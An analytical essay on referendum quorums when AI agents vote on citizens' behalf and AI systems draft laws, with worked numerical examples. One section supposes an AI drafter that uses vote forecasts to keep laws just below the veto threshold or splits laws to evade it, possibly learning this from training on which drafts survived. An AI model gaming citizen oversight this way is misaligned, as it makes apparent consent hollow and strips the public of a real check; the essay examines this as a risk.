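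In Herrera and Mattozzi's model of two campaigning parties, halving the cost of bringing out voters has the same effect as doubling the stakes. In their numerical example, this would raise turnout without a quorum from 50% to 67%, and the highest quorum at which both sides always campaign from 16% to 24%. If a law stood unless 20% of the electorate voted against it, its supporters wouldn't campaign at the old cost, and its opponents would win if about 35% of the electorate were on their side. At the new cost, both sides would campaign and the opponents would need a majority.

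So cheaper campaigns could make a moderate quorum almost irrelevant if both sides have the same tools and people don't start ignoring the extra messages. If only the government has the tools, they are more likely to protect its drafts.

### Software that votes for people

*Augmented democracy* is the idea that each citizen could have a personal AI agent that votes on their behalf. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) fine-tuned six language models and tested how well they could predict people's policy preferences, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. *DAO-AI* (2025) tested an AI voter on more than 3,000 past proposals in blockchain organisations and found that it generally agreed with the actual results. These studies are evidence that software can predict opinions reasonably well, but not that people want it to vote for them. *Shareholder Democracy with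 AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes such agents for investors, and notes that only 2% of those eligible joined a Vanguard pilot that let them choose a policy for how the fund manager votes their shares.

If the agents became common, turnout would be a much weaker measure of public interest. Today, 200,000 No votes show that 200,000 people cared enough to make some effort. An agent votes whether or not its owner has heard of the proposal. If 300,000 people in the region had agents that always voted, those agents alone would meet a 30% turnout quorum. Strategic abstention would then fail unless enough owners switched their agents off.

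Whether a veto meets its quorum could depend on how voting agents are designed. Suppose 600,000 people use the same agent, which votes No for 30% of them, votes Yes for 25% and abstains for the rest. If nobody else votes, there are 180,000 No votes and 150,000 Yes votes, so the No side wins but misses the 20% quorum and the law stands. Now suppose nobody changes their mind, but a software update makes the agent abstain less often and vote No for 35%. There are then 210,000 No votes and the law falls.

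Even rounding could decide the result. Fulay and colleagues have the software estimate the probability that each investor supports a proposal, and they let a fund either round each estimate to a whole vote or add up the probabilities. Suppose 400,000 citizens rely on the software, which gives 300,000 of them a 45% chance of opposing a law and the other 100,000 a 90% chance. If nobody else votes, rounding produces 100,000 No votes and 300,000 Yes votes, so the law stands. Adding the probabilities produces 225,000 No votes and 175,000 Yes votes, enough for a veto.

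Accurate AI agents would solve the problem that quorums are meant to address. Bhatt and colleagues' Polkadot study treats a quorum as a matter of inferring what non-voters want, and there would be little to infer if software already knew. But accuracy may vary between groups, and Fulay and colleagues warn that people who delegate everything may lose the ability to judge the issues. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) discusses a vote in the Swiss city of Aarau in which 1,703 of 14,310 eligible people took part. It considers AI representatives as a way to make up for low turnout but still calls participation irreplaceable. A simple precaution would be to count a vote towards a threshold only if a person has confirmed it. *Toward Web 4.0* suggests capping the voting power of AI agents, but notes that no blockchain organisation enforces such a cap.

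### A drafter that can predict the vote

FiscalNote, a company that sells software to governments, already forecasts which bills will pass, according to NPR. Predicting a veto vote is harder, because the forecaster has to know both who will turn out and what they think. Nobody has shown that AI can do this reliably, but a drafter with good forecasts could exploit a quorum in several ways.

If a veto requires No votes from 20% of an electorate of one million, a draft survives whenever fewer than 200,000 people vote against it, however unpopular it is. Suppose the AI drafter's forecasts of the No vote have a standard error of 3 percentage points, and it accepts a 5% risk of reaching the quorum. It can write laws that it expects about 15% of the electorate to vote against. If the error falls to 1 point, that limit rises to about 18%, so better forecasts would let the drafter make fewer concessions.

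It could also split a law into separate ones. Suppose a law has three parts, a different 10% of the electorate votes against each, and few others vote. The whole law would face 30% opposition and be blocked, but three separate laws would each face only 10% and stand. Separate votes would then be a way around the veto, although they are otherwise a good remedy for omnibus laws.

If its developers trained it on which drafts had survived, the AI system could learn to stay below the threshold without being hostile to citizens or being asked to do so. A long run of laws without a veto would then look like public consent, when it might only show that the system was good at predicting which drafts would survive.

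A drafter's ability to forecast votes is less worrying when a referendum has no quorum. If the drafter expects that any majority of voters could block its law, it has to win over some likely opponents, as Swiss lawmakers do. Forecasting would then help it find a compromise rather than evade a veto that is hard to use.

### Too hard or too easy?

A veto that is too hard to use leaves citizens dependent on the drafter's goodwill. If turnout in the region is usually 15%, for example, they could rarely meet a 20% quorum. Pettit and other republican philosophers consider this dependence a loss of freedom even if the drafter treats citizens well, because citizens couldn't stop it from treating them badly. *Digital Domination* (2025) makes this argument about AI, which it says already exposes users to arbitrary and unaccountable power through advertising and social media.

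But an easy veto can block a lot of good policy. Suppose that each of the 500 measures would benefit most people, but a different 3% of the electorate strongly objects to each. Under a rule like Lido's 0.5%, all 500 would fail, and people who suffer under the old laws would continue to suffer. Automatic objections by AI agents would make this even more likely. The loss could be large if AI drafts well, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor interviewed by NPR, thinks AI could reduce mistakes and human prejudice in lawmaking.

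Much of this conflict comes from using one threshold to decide both whether enough people object to justify a vote and whether most voters object. Switzerland separates these questions, using signatures to force a vote and a simple majority to decide it. In the region, 10,000 verified signatures could suspend an AI-drafted law, and a vote of 165,000 to 135,000 against the law would then block it. Limiting the number of drafts open at once would give people time to read them, and measures that are hard to reverse could require active approval.

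The region might still want a low quorum, so that a few thousand people couldn't overturn a law when turnout is low. The best argument for a high quorum is that elected representatives have already debated the law. That argument fails if the draft takes effect without going through parliament, and it is weak if members passed the draft without reading it.
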